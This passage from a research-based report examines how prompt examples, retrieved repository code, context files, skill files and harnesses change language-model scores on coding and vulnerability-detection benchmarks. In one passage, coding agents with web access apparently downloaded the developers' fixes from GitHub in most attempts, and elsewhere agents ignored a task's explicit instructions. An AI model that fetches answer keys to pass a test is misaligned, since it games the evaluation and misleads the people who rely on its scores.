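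In C and C++, examples again most clearly affected the threshold for answering yes. On PrimeVul, a carefully checked set of functions in these languages, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B almost always answered no without examples and always answered yes with examples chosen from its mistakes. Its accuracy was 50.0% both times, but its F1 rose from 0.004 to 0.667. GPT-5-mini's accuracy stayed between 53.5% and 57.5% whatever the examples. The one exception was on another dataset, DiverseVul, where similar examples raised Qwen's accuracy from 49.7% to 65.9%.

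Choosing examples by the model's mistakes may also amount to choosing them by label. If a model says yes too often, most of its mistakes are false alarms, so most of the examples will have the label "no". Gemma's results in a variant of the JavaScript test fit this pattern. It flagged 91% of the flawed packages with random examples, almost none with examples drawn from its mistakes, and all of them with examples it had judged correctly. Anyone comparing selection methods should therefore keep the number of examples with each label the same across methods.

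A model can have an extreme threshold even when the prompt contains no examples, as Qwen did when it always answered "no" on PrimeVul. *Diverse LLMs vs. Vulnerabilities* (2025) left examples out of its detection prompts because of a reasonable concern that they could bias models towards particular flaws.

### Negatives that the model never sees

Some papers use "negative" for a question the model answered wrongly, not for an item outside a category. *Failures Are the Stepping Stones to Success* (Liang, Ying and colleagues, July 2025) uses such questions to choose better examples for reasoning tasks. For each test question, the method finds a similar one that GPT-3.5-Turbo got wrong. It then finds the closest question the model got right, and puts only that question and its correct solution in the prompt.

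The new method worked better than showing the model its failures. Prompts with one correct and one incorrect solution, labelled as such, did not beat prompts with two similar correct solutions on any of the seven datasets. On GSM8K, the prompts with an incorrect solution scored 71.7% and those with two correct solutions scored 73.1%. The new method scored 78.6%, only 0.3 points above the score with no examples.

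Using failures to choose too many of the examples could lower accuracy. In a task of joining the last letters of words, accuracy was 83.7% when failures guided the choice of two of the six examples, but 79.2% when they guided four. Liang and colleagues suggest that the extra examples were too unlike the test question. The pattern is uneven, since accuracy was 82.4% with five, and on commonsense questions the best result came from using failures to choose all six. The study supports trying a few examples chosen this way, but it offers no evidence on how many negative cases to show a yes-or-no detector.

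### Scoring matched pairs

A detector can score well without finding the flaw, by recognising code that looks risky. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) found that models trained on flawed functions and unrelated safe ones often flagged repaired functions too. Testing a flawed function alongside its fixed version exposes this, because the two share almost everything except the flaw.

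*From Lab to Reality* (Lu and Lagaisse, 2025) collected 263 such pairs from Linux and Chromium, among 13,326 functions in the same files. About 2% of the functions were flawed, which is closer to real use than a balanced test is. *Pair accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the model flags the flawed version and passes the fixed one. One detector, trained for the task on an older dataset, caught every flawed function but got no pairs right. Among four general language models from 2024 and early 2025, the best pair accuracy was 5.75%, from Mistral-Small-24B with examples. Examples made the other three models worse.

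Guessing yes or no at random would get 25% of pairs right, so these models must usually have given both versions the same answer. But random guessing would also get 25% of pairs exactly backwards. Evaluators should therefore report reversed pairs too, especially since

TPR − FPR = (share of pairs correct) − (share of pairs reversed)

Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 pairs right and 10 backwards, flags both versions in 50, and passes both in 10. Its TPR is 80% and its FPR is 60%. The 20-point difference equals the percentage of pairs it gets right minus the percentage it gets backwards (30 − 10).

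Pair scores also depend on how the test presents the pairs. *TREAT* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 judged both versions correctly in 90.8% of PrimeVul pairs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro called both versions vulnerable in 72.4%. No model exceeded 69.5% accuracy on single PrimeVul functions, so the paired test must have been much easier for GPT-4.1, possibly because it saw both versions at once. A report should state whether the model judged the two versions together or separately.

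### Controls for a detection test

The most useful control is to vary the numbers of positive and negative examples independently. These are invented results for the tutoring company:

| Positive examples | Negative examples | TPR | FPR | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70% | 20% | 1.4 |
| 4 | 0 | 87% | 40% | 1.4 |
| 0 | 4 | 55% | 10% | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 84% | 17% | 1.9 |
| 4 | 4 | 86% | 15% | 2.1 |

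Here, examples from a single class just move the model's threshold, and it discriminates better only when it sees examples from both classes. Comparing the three rows that have four examples each rules out prompt length as the explanation. If the company had tested only the conditions in the first two rows, it might have reported that examples raise the share of mistakes the model finds by 17 points.

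Evaluators should report both error rates, 1 − TPR and FPR, along with the prevalence of positives in the test. It also helps to score different kinds of negatives separately. *Supervision versus Demonstration-Based In-Context Learning for Multiword Expression Classification* (2026) did this for two kinds of negatives in a language task. Including examples from both classes largely stopped the models from always answering no, but Llama 3.1 8B then produced many false positives, while Qwen 2.5 missed more of the positives. If the harness records a probability or a rating, the evaluator can compare contexts at several thresholds and use practice items to choose a threshold.

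When the model judges each item separately with the same prompt, the evaluator can measure the true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate on a balanced test set, then put the real prevalence into the precision formula. Using a balanced set reduces the uncertainty in the TPR. If 50 of 500 solutions contain a mistake, a measured TPR of 80% has a standard error of 5.7 points, compared with 2.5 points if 250 do.

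That calculation works only if the negatives resemble those the detector will encounter in use. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 40% of look-alikes and 5% of ordinary correct solutions, and 10% of the correct solutions it encounters are look-alikes. The overall FPR is then 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 5% = 8.5%. With a TPR of 80% and a prevalence of 10%, precision is 0.51. Using the look-alike rate alone would give a precision of 0.18, which could lead an evaluator to reject a usable detector.

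## Choosing the repository code shown to the model

A software project is usually too long to fit in a prompt, so evaluators who test a model on real code must choose which parts of the project to show it. In one of the first large tests of this kind, changing which parts were shown more than doubled a model's score.

### SWE-bench and the files that needed editing

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, collected 2,294 bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python repositories (a repository is the store of a project's code and its history). The model had to write a change to the code that would pass the project's tests. The average project had 438,000 lines, so the harness selected files to put in the prompt. In the main setting it used BM25, a text search that ranks files by the words they share with the report. In the "oracle" setting, it supplied the files that the developers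 had edited in their own fix. A third setting used the same files but hid everything more than 15 lines from an edit. These are the results for Claude 2, the best model in the main comparison when the study first came out:

| Code in the prompt | Share of the edited files included | Reports resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Text search, up to 13,000 tokens | 29.6% | 1.96% |
| Text search, up to 27,000 tokens | 44.4% | 1.87% |
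| Text search, up to 50,000 tokens | 51.1% | 1.22% |
| The edited files | All | 4.80% |
| The edited files, only the lines near an edit | All, shortened | 5.93% |

With a higher token limit, the search found more of the right files, but Claude 2 resolved 28 reports instead of 45. Jimenez and colleagues think the models had trouble locating the relevant code in so much text. The last row supports this, since hiding most of the code in the right files raised the score again.

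The oracle setting tests whether a model can fix a bug when it is given the right files. Scores in this setting are a poor predictor of performance in ordinary use, because an engineer with a new bug report doesn't know which files to edit. The setting may also leave out unedited code that the model needs to understand the problem.

The choice of files also affected the comparison between models. With text search, Claude 2 resolved almost three times as many reports as SWE-Llama 13b, an open model that the researchers had trained for the task. The gap was much smaller when the models were given the edited files: Claude 2 resolved 4.80% of reports and SWE-Llama 3.97%. SWE-Llama's training prompts had included the relevant files, so it may have performed poorly when the search returned the wrong ones.

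### Code that works and code that is secure

SWE-bench measured only whether code worked, but *A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) also tested whether it was secure. Its 145 tasks came from publicly recorded security flaws in 51 open-source projects. For each task, the researchers took the project as it stood just before the fix, removed the flawed code and asked a model to rewrite it from a description of its function that didn't mention security. They then ran the project with the new code, and counted the code as secure if it passed tests of whether it worked and resisted an attack. This standard is slightly generous, because in a sample of 40 tasks, variants of the attack broke 7.3% of the code that had resisted the original.

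The researchers compared 13 ways of choosing code from the project, 11 designed to help a model write working code and two designed with security in mind. They also ran six controls. Running these 19 setups on 145 tasks with six models, three times each, produced 49,590 pieces of code. The table shows some of the results. The prompt always included the file the model had to complete, called the target file here.

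| Added to the target file | Works | Works and is secure | Works but is exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.9% | 12.6% | 44.3% |
| A general security reminder | 55.1% | 13.9% | 41.2% |
| Security code from another project | 56.2% | 12.9% | 43.3% |
| About 118,000 tokens of the project | 60.9% | 12.1% | 48.8% |
| ProCC-Multi, which combines several searches | 65.1% | 14.9% | 50.2% |
| Code that the agent Claude Code selected | 63.8% | 16.3% | 47.5% |
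| CodeGuarder, which adds general security knowledge | 58.8% | 16.8% | 42.0% |
| Source-sink, which traces untrusted input to sensitive operations | 61.2% | 18.1% | 43.1% |
| Code that experts marked as relevant to security | 62.3% | 24.8% | 37.5% |

ProCC-Multi produced the most working code, 8.2 percentage points more than the target file alone, but 5.9 of those points were code that an attacker could exploit. Among the 11 methods designed to produce working code, the largest gain in secure code was 3.7 points. None of the 11 differed significantly from the target file alone in secure code, but some may help a little, because the study could reliably detect only differences of about 5.6 points or more.

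Source-sink gained a significant 5.5 points, closing 45% of the gap to the result with expert-marked code. The experts knew about the flaw when they marked the code, so their context is also an oracle. It helps show what models can do with the right material, but no product could supply it for an unknown flaw.

The ranking of the methods also depended on the grader. Software that checks code for known warning signs gave different results from the real attacks on 36.8% of the working code. ProCC-Multi and CodeGuarder ranked higher when the software was the grader, while Claude Code's selection and Source-sink ranked higher under the attacks.

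### Exposure, imitation, dilution and priming

In one task, the model has to rewrite part of the GIF reader in libjpeg-turbo, an image library. The code has to reject images with a width or height of zero, or the program will try to divide by zero. The task description doesn't mention this check, but readers for other image formats in the project contain it. Four of the methods retrieved code without the check, and GPT-5.4 wrote a reader that worked but was vulnerable to the attack in every run. A fifth method retrieved the check from the Targa reader. GPT-5.4 copied it, and its code was secure in every run.

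Yu and colleagues call this kind of benefit *exposure*, where the prompt contains a safeguard that the model can reuse. They consider three other ways context might change the result. In *imitation*, the model copies insecure code, as it might if the search returned an image reader without the Targa check. In *dilution*, the check is in the prompt, but the model fails to pick it out from thousands of lines of other code. In *priming*, security code from an unrelated project leads the model to write more careful code, even though the project's code contains nothing about image sizes.

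To test these explanations, they started with the expert-marked code and changed one element at a time, using three of the models. The evidence for exposure is strong. Removing one kind of safeguard lowered the share of secure code by 3.9 to 8.1 points, depending on the kind. Replacing it with irrelevant code of the same length lowered the share by nearly as much, 3.6 to 7.7 points, so the shorter prompt didn't cause the drop. However, some of the loss had little to do with security. About four in ten of the answers that no longer counted as secure had stopped working altogether, probably because a safeguard can also show the model how to use the project's functions.

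Similar evidence supports the idea that models imitate insecure code in the prompt. On the 74 tasks whose projects contained an insecure example, adding one to the prompt raised the share of working but exploitable code by 6.3 points, even though the safeguard was still there. Adding irrelevant code of the same length raised it by 0.6 points.

The results for dilution are mixed. Adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code raised the share of exploitable code by at most 0.9 points. But placing a safeguard in the middle of the context lowered the share of secure code by 5.9 points when the context was 64,000 tokens long, compared with 0.6 points at 4,000 tokens. Longer contexts can also give the model more code to imitate. When the researchers raised the limit for the method that had found the Targa check from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, the share of prompts with an insecure example rose from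 41% to 90%, and the share of secure code fell from 16.6% to 14.6%.

Priming had little effect. Showing the model security code from another project raised the secure code score by 0.3 points. The reminder raised it by 1.3 points but lowered the working code score by 1.8 points, partly because some of the resulting programs rejected harmless input.

Agents that searched the project themselves wrote more working code than the best retrieval method with the same model, but the share of their code that was secure changed by only −1.3 to +0.5 points. They found the relevant safeguard in 27 to 36% of runs, and only 9% of their searches used security terms. When they found and used a safeguard, 34.5% of their code was secure, compared with 12.7% when they never saw it. The true benefit is probably smaller than this difference, since safeguards may be easier to find in easier tasks.

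### Whether more code helps a model find flaws

Studies of vulnerability detection seem to disagree about whether extra code helps. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (Lira, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) concluded that models generally did best when they saw only the function they had to judge. *ChainVul* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) and *MONO* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that more code helped.

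| Study | Functions tested | Code added | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lira and colleagues | Only flawed ones | The functions it calls, or those that call it | Large losses for two models, little change for two |
| Sun and colleagues | Flawed and fixed versions | Code involved in the known flaw | F1 up 7.5–13.0%, pair accuracy up 5.9–15.8% |
| Gao and colleagues | Flawed and fixed versions | Code gathered by tracing the known flaw | F1 up 3–15%, pair accuracy up 1.5–7.2% |

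The first study can't tell us whether the models became better or worse at detection. Its best result, from Gemini 3 Flash with the function alone, was an accuracy of 0.9853 and an F1 of 0.9926. Those are the figures we would expect if every function were flawed. With no safe functions there can be no false alarms, so precision is 1, accuracy equals the true-positive rate, and

F1 = 2 × 0.9853 / (1 + 0.9853) = 0.9926

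Lira and colleagues confirm that the test contained only vulnerable functions. A program that always answered "vulnerable" would therefore score 100% and beat all four models.

GPT-4.1 Mini judged 237 functions both with and without the functions they call in the prompt. Including the called functions lowered its score from 73.8% to 54.0%, meaning that it flagged fewer flawed functions. It might also have raised fewer false alarms, which the test could not measure.

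Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, measured how strongly F1 favors models that flag functions often, even when half the functions are safe. They gave seven models pairs from six sets, where each pair was a flawed function and its fixed version. F1 had a correlation of 0.86 with how often a model flagged both versions, but only 0.16 with how often it judged both correctly. On the largest set, GPT-5.2 had the highest F1, although it flagged both versions in 82% of pairs and judged both correctly in only 11%.

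The headline comparison in the first study also used different functions for different prompts, because not every function had callers or callees available. On the 237 functions that were shown with the functions they call, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 99.2% without the extra code and 97.9% with it. The headline comparison set that 97.9% against the model's 97.6% on 451 functions shown alone, which made the extra code seem to help slightly. Of the 12 comparisons that used the same functions, three were statistically significant. In two of these, scores were higher with the function alone, and in the third they were higher with callers added than with callees added.

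Some evidence suggests that the high scores didn't come only from a tendency to answer yes. A reviewer read 251 of Haiku's explanations for functions shown alone and gave 93.6% of them full marks. Still, a model might explain just as convincingly why the fixed version was flawed.

The other two studies used fixed versions and counted a warning only if it identified the right cause, so a model had little to gain from answering yes more often. However, the judge model that Sun and colleagues used to check the causes agreed with human reviewers on only 66 to 78% of the reports, depending on which model had written them. They also describe a function with 67 direct callers and callees, only one of which mattered to the flaw. Adding every neighbour, as the first study did, can therefore add a lot of irrelevant code along with the useful code.

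Carefully selected code probably helps models find flaws, while adding code indiscriminately may not. But both studies that found gains chose the code by working back from a known flaw. They measured how well a model uses the right code, and someone searching for unknown flaws would still have to find that code.

Agents may be good at finding the relevant code when they know what to look for. In Sun and colleagues' tests, agents asked to detect flaws saw at least 87% of the key lines on average, even when they missed the flaw. The agents in *A.S.E 2.0* saw safeguards at a much lower rate, perhaps because nobody had told them that security mattered.

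### Whether the code shown can settle the answer

Evaluators can't reasonably mark a model wrong for missing a flaw if the prompt doesn't contain enough information to identify it. One of the flaws in Lira and colleagues' study comes from libgit2, a library for managing code history. When one of its functions receives an empty message, it reports success but returns a null pointer. This is harmless if every caller checks the pointer before using it, but one caller doesn't, and the first function's code alone doesn't show that.

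Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, looked for such cases in three popular datasets. Of the 300 functions they examined that were labelled as vulnerable, only 151 were. Identifying the vulnerability in all 151 required information from outside the function, most often about another function or the values that callers could pass in. Yet a simple classifier given only word counts scored about as well as the best published detectors, another sign that a detector can score well without finding the flaw.

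Cichoń and Dmitruk found something similar when they trained a simple classifier on language models' internal activations. It ranked the flawed version of a function above the fixed one in 81 to 82% of pairs, so the function's text must contain clues to the label. But the classifier relied on code that fixes tend to add, such as an extra check, and the absence of a check doesn't establish that the program needs one.

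A careful reviewer might still reasonably object to a function that divides by an unchecked number, whatever its callers do. The function's code is enough to tell whether some input would make it crash, but whether the program is vulnerable also depends on whether an attacker can supply that input. An evaluator who wants to show only the function can ask whether any input would crash it, as long as they relabel the answer key to match.

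Gao and colleagues estimate that 16.7% of the flaws in MegaVul, a large dataset, can't be identified even from the whole repository. Their software failed to explain 19.85% of the flaws it processed, and when they checked 100 of these failures by hand, they judged 84 to be undecidable from the code (0.1985 × 0.84 = 16.7%). In one case, the fix stopped a program from giving service accounts a placeholder email address, but nothing in the code had indicated that they shouldn't have one. The estimate is rough, because some failures may reflect the limits of the software.

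Yu and colleagues checked their tasks for this problem. Experts judged that a model could work out the security requirement from the description and target file in 38 of the 145 tasks. In another 99, it would also need the code the experts had marked, and in the remaining eight even that wasn't enough. One of the 99 comes from OpenEMR, a medical records program, where the code must check that a user has a particular permission before letting them amend a patient's record. The permission's name appears in a different file. With only the target file, the models wrote no secure code in 18 attempts, but with the expert-marked code they succeeded in 12. The score of zero is therefore weak evidence about whether they can write a permission check.

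A separate check is whether each task can be solved by editing only the region of code the model is allowed to change. For each task, a reviewer who hadn't seen the official fix wrote another solution within that region. These solutions worked for 143 of the 145 tasks, and the official code for that region worked for the other two.

Evaluators can run a similar check by giving two experts exactly what the model will see and letting them answer "can't tell". They should report results on the decidable tasks separately. Suppose a model solves 20 of 38 decidable tasks and 5 of the other 107. Its overall score is 25/145 = 17.2%, but it solved 20/38 = 52.6% of the tasks for which it had enough information.

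### Controls for a test of code context

An evaluator comparing ways of choosing code should give them all the same token limit, one that fits every model's context window. In SWE-bench, the edited files fitted into Claude 2's window for 96.4% of tasks but into ChatGPT-3.5's for only 58.1%. Counting tokens the same way for every model also helps, since Jimenez and colleagues found that the Llama models' tokeniser split text into 42% more tokens than GPT-4's. Prompts may still differ in length under a shared limit, so the evaluator should report the actual lengths as well. Under the 8,000-token limit in *A.S.E 2.0*, the methods added between 3,100 and 7,900 tokens on average.

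A run with only the target file provides the baseline. Any difference from it could come from what the added code says or merely from the presence of more text, and a *placebo context* helps to separate the two. This is added material that carries no help for the task. With a placebo, the total effect splits into two parts:

context − baseline = (context − placebo) + (placebo − baseline)

For Source-sink, the 5.5-point gain (18.1 − 12.6) consists of 5.2 points over the placebo (18.1 − 12.9) and 0.3 points from the placebo itself (12.9 − 12.6). The placebo was security code from another project and averaged almost the same length, 3,900 tokens against 4,100 for Source-sink. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the project's own code, although the 5.2-point difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

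The right placebo depends on which explanation the evaluator wants to rule out. Security code from elsewhere controls for subject matter, but it may not be a pure placebo, because it can teach general habits such as checking for zero. Irrelevant code controls for length and position if it matches the repository code in both.

Two retrieval methods usually differ in the code they select, its order and its length, so comparing them doesn't show which difference mattered. Evaluators learn more by adding or removing a single element of one context, with a matched placebo for each change. Subtracting the placebo's effect of 0.6 points from the insecure example's 6.3 leaves 5.7 points that we can attribute to the example's content. Evaluators should run both versions on the same tasks and leave out tasks where the edit is impossible.

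Tasks from the same project aren't independent, because they may rely on the same safeguard. Six of the 51 projects in *A.S.E 2.0* supplied 67 of the 145 tasks. Yu and colleagues therefore calculated their margins of error by repeatedly drawing whole projects, rather than individual tasks, at random with replacement.

Suppose the tutoring company tests a coding model on 120 tasks from 12 of its projects. Adding repository code fixes 12 answers and breaks 2, a gain of 10/120 = 8.3 points. But nine of the 12 fixes come from one project with 20 tasks, where the model needed to see the same permission check each time. In the other 11 projects, the added code fixes three answers and breaks two, a gain of 1/100 = 1 point. Estimating the margin of error by resampling individual tasks would treat the nine fixes as nine separate pieces of evidence. Resampling whole projects would give a much wider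 margin, because some samples would leave out that project and others would include it more than once.

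## Instruction files and the agent harness

Most of the tests so far used a prompt that the evaluator had fixed before the model wrote anything. A coding agent starts with a short prompt and gathers the rest of its context as it works. The harness sends the model a preamble (a system prompt and descriptions of the available tools) along with the task. The model replies with an action, such as searching the project or running a test. The harness carries out the action, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back. If aₜ is the action at step t and rₜ is its result, the context grows like this:

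c₁ = preamble + task

cₜ₊₁ = cₜ + aₜ + rₜ

The evaluator chooses the first context, c₁, and the tools, but every later context depends on what the model does. SILT's *The Model Is Not the Agent* (2026), a newsletter from a small testing organisation, adds that the harness controls how much of the conversation the model can still see and which actions need permission.

An agent can also find material that the evaluator meant to withhold. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked SWE-bench tasks. In early runs with web access, agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the developers' fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the agents' network access.

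### Context files and success rates

A *context file*, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, gives a coding agent standing instructions about a repository. It may describe the layout of the code, the commands that run the tests and the project's conventions. More than 60,000 open-source repositories have one, and some harnesses include a command that makes the agent write the file.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, a study first released in February and later revised, tested whether these files help agents solve more tasks. They used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench whose repositories had no context files. They also built 138 new tasks from 12 less popular Python repositories whose developers had written such files. Four agents attempted each task once without a context file and once with a file generated by the agent's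 own model. On the new tasks, they also made an attempt with the developers' file. These are the success rates:

| Model and harness | Lite, no file | Lite, generated | New tasks, no file | New tasks, generated | New tasks, developers' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | 59.9% | 58.7% | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.2, Codex | 56.6% | 54.4% | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.1 mini, Codex | 47.7% | 47.6% | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
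| Qwen3-30B-Coder, Qwen Code | 31.1% | 32.4% | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

On average, the generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite (p = 0.87) and 2 points on the new tasks (p = 0.37), while the developers' files raised it by 2.4 points (p = 0.21). None of these differences is statistically significant. The cost increases are much clearer. Generated files raised the average cost per task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the new tasks, and developers' files raised it by up to 19%.

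Gloaguen and colleagues also report that the developers' files beat the generated ones by "a significant margin of 7%". The 7% is a relative difference, and the gap in the table averages 4.2 points. Its p-value of 0.038 is the smallest of four comparisons, so the difference would not be statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

Some later papers describe the findings more negatively than the revised text supports. *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026), for example, says that the files generally reduced success. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) more accurately describes the effects in controlled studies as mixed.

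### What the agents did with the instructions

Although the files didn't help, the agents probably followed the instructions in them. Gloaguen and colleagues examined the commands that the agents ran and found that they used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task on average when a context file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't. Part of this gap may reflect differences between projects, since developers who mention uv probably use it. But agents also used project-specific tools more often with the files than without them on the same tasks.

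The agents also ran more tests and searched and read more files when they had a context file, but they didn't solve more tasks. Most of the generated files included an overview of the repository, but agents didn't reach the files they needed to edit any sooner. GPT-5.1 mini took longer to reach them because it spent steps finding and rereading a context file that was already in its prompt. Removing the testing instructions from the generated files cut GPT-5.2's costs by 21% on the new tasks and 16% on SWE-bench Lite, with no significant change in success.

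The generated files may have been unhelpful because they repeated what the agents could read elsewhere. When the researchers deleted all other documentation from the new tasks' repositories, generated files raised success by 2.7% on average for the three agents they tested. An agent's score with a context file therefore depends on what other documentation the evaluator leaves in the repository.

The study also didn't measure whether context files achieve some of their other purposes. Its tests checked whether the code worked, but a developer may write a context file mainly to make the agent follow the project's naming rules. To measure that benefit, an evaluator would also have to grade the code's style.

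### How small an effect 138 tasks can show

If an agent solves half of 138 tasks, the standard error of its success rate is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 138) = 0.043, or 4.3 points

A 2-point effect is too small to detect reliably with 138 tasks, although comparing the agent's results task by task helps a little. If adding a context file changes the outcome on 20% of the tasks, fixing about as many as it breaks, the standard error of the change is √(0.20/138) = 3.8 points. Detecting a 2-point effect 80% of the time requires a standard error of about 2/2.8 = 0.7 points, which would take roughly 3,900 tasks.

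Averaging over four agents gives a more precise estimate. A p-value of 0.21 corresponds to about 1.25 standard errors, so the 2.4-point gain from developers' files has a standard error of about 1.9 points and a 95% interval of roughly −1 to +6 points. The data are compatible with no effect, but also with a gain that many developers would pay 19% more for.

### Showing that an effect is small

A large p-value means that the evaluator has not found an effect. To claim that any effect is smaller than a stated size, the evaluator needs an *equivalence test*. The usual method is to run *two one-sided tests*. Before seeing the results, the evaluator picks a margin δ, the smallest effect that would matter. One test checks whether the data rule out a loss of δ or more, and the other checks whether they rule out a gain of δ or more. If D is the measured change and SE its standard error, both tests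 succeed at the 5% level when

(D + δ)/SE > 1.645 and (δ − D)/SE > 1.645

This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −δ and +δ.

Suppose the tutoring company tests a coding agent with and without a context file and sets δ at 5 points. These are three invented outcomes:

| Tasks | Fixed with the file | Broken with the file | Change | 90% interval | Effect found? | Shown to be under 5 points? |
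|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 2 | +2.0 | −5.3 to +9.3 | No | No |
| 200 | 11 | 9 | +1.0 | −2.7 to +4.7 | No | Yes |
| 2,000 | 120 | 80 | +2.0 | +0.8 to +3.2 | Yes | Yes |

With 200 tasks, the standard error is √20/200 = 2.24 points, and the two test values are 6/2.24 = 2.7 and 4/2.24 = 1.8. Both exceed 1.645, so the company can conclude that the file changes the success rate by less than 5 points. With 50 tasks, it can't conclude much. With 2,000, it can conclude that the file helps, but by too little to matter by its own margin.

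Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, applied this method to 288 runs on tasks from three Python repositories. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted 17, three times in each of three conditions:

| Context | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| No file | 24 of 45 (53.3%) | 30 of 51 (58.8%) |
| AGENTS.md always in the prompt | 25 of 45 (55.6%) | 29 of 51 (56.9%) |
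| A set of documentation pages to consult when needed | 25 of 45 (55.6%) | 27 of 51 (52.9%) |

Khatri found that every difference between conditions was smaller than 10 points for Claude Code and 15 points for Codex. But a simulation showed that a study of 17 tasks would miss even a 30-point effect 43% of the time. These 10- and 15-point bounds were tight because most tasks were so easy or so hard that an agent got the same result in all nine attempts. Those tasks kept the measured differences small and steady, which narrowed the intervals, but they also gave the context file little chance to make a difference. Khatri therefore calls the bounds descriptive and estimates that reliably detecting a 10-point effect would take 120 to 200 tasks.

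Khatri also tested Codex on four tasks that it sometimes passed and sometimes failed. Codex succeeded in 7 of 12 attempts (58%) without a context file and 5 of 12 (42%) with one. The paper describes this as a test with the power to detect an effect, but the two conditions differ by only two successes.

In the paper's simulation, going from 3 to 10 repeats raised the chance of detecting a 15-point effect from 13% to 58%, which doesn't match its advice that adding repeats "barely helps". Adding tasks is still better, because it also makes the results more representative.

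The failed attempts are better evidence that the effect is small. Khatri looked at attempts that had failed only a few tests and found mistakes that general advice about a repository wouldn't have prevented. One task required refreshing a login token before it expired, but the agent's code waited for a request to fail and then retried it. Rerunning two such tasks with the context file never turned a consistent failure into a success.

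One context file, which included a warning that the full test suite took over 20 minutes, did seem to save time. With the file, Claude Code ran the suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and the average attempt took 2,066 seconds instead of 2,689. This comes from only a handful of tasks, but it fits the earlier finding that agents follow these instructions. A warning about slow tests can therefore shorten attempts, though advice to run more tests lengthens them.

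### Skill files

A *skill file* contains instructions for one kind of job, such as writing tests with a particular library, and may come with scripts or templates. Two benchmarks published in 2026 give very different estimates of how much skill files help.

*SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests 98 public software engineering skills, with ten tasks written for each. Four combinations of model and harness attempted every task once with the skill and once without it, giving 3,920 pairs of runs. The average share of tests passed was 76.6% without the skill and 76.9% with it. The researchers found no significant effect for 92 of the skills, which they distinguish from an effect of zero. Of the other six, four helped and two did harm.

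Six significant results are about what we would expect by chance, since testing 98 useless skills at the 5% level would produce up to five false positives on average. The strongest case for a real benefit is a skill for the Viper configuration library, which raised the score by 17.7 points and helped in all four combinations. Without the skill, half of the attempts didn't use the library. The largest loss was 17.0 points, from a skill whose templates led agents to put files in the wrong place despite the task's explicit instructions.

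Han and colleagues also report that 40 of the 98 effects changed direction when the same model moved from one harness to another. This is weak evidence that the harness matters, because nearly half would change direction if the effects were only random variation around zero.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, found a much larger benefit. Their skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5% on 87 tasks, across 18 combinations of model and harness. Part of the difference comes from the choice of tasks, since skills added 28.8 points in natural science, where models may not know the specialist procedures, and 11.6 in software engineering. The average is also probably inflated, because reviewers rejected tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference. The result shows that a suitable skill can help a great deal, but it is a poor estimate of a typical skill's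 effect.

The source of a skill also affects scores. Three agents scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower when they had to write their own skills before starting than when they had none. Skills based on successful runs did better in *Learning by Doing* (2026). On EnterpriseOps-Gym, a set of office-software tasks, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 45.3% with skills at its lowest reasoning effort, compared with 35.8% without them at its highest.

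### The same model in different harnesses

Liu and Han tested how much the harness affects a score by running seven models in three harnesses: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. They also repeated many runs without changing anything. In the median comparison, changing the harness changed the outcome of 13% of the 45 hardest tasks. Repeating a run in the same harness also changed 13%, while changing the model changed 26%.

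They ran four of the models on another 445 tasks as well. The table shows the difference in success rates in points, with 90% intervals. (For Claude Opus 5.5, it covers only the 391 tasks completed in all three harnesses.)

| Model | Claude Code minus mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code minus OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | −1.8 (−4.7 to +1.1) | +2.9 (−0.3 to +6.1) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −1.4 (−3.7 to +1.0) | +7.9 (+4.8 to +10.9) |
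| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | +1.6 (0.0 to +3.2) | −0.2 (−1.8 to +1.4) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +2.0 (+0.4 to +3.9) | +1.8 (+0.2 to +3.5) |

All four intervals in the first column lie within 5 points of zero, so this is a much stronger equivalence result than Khatri's. The average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent was 0.2 points, with an interval of −0.9 to +1.2.

The large exception is OpenCode with Qwen3.8-27B. Some of the model's replies hit the output length limit. Claude Code prompted the model to continue when this happened, but OpenCode didn't. Of the 34 attempts that ended this way, 33 failed. Raising the limit seemed to help, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.076).

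*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found a similar pattern with other models. The harness explained 0.3% of the variation in outcomes, the model 2.7% and the task 32%. But one model scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one harness than in the other two.

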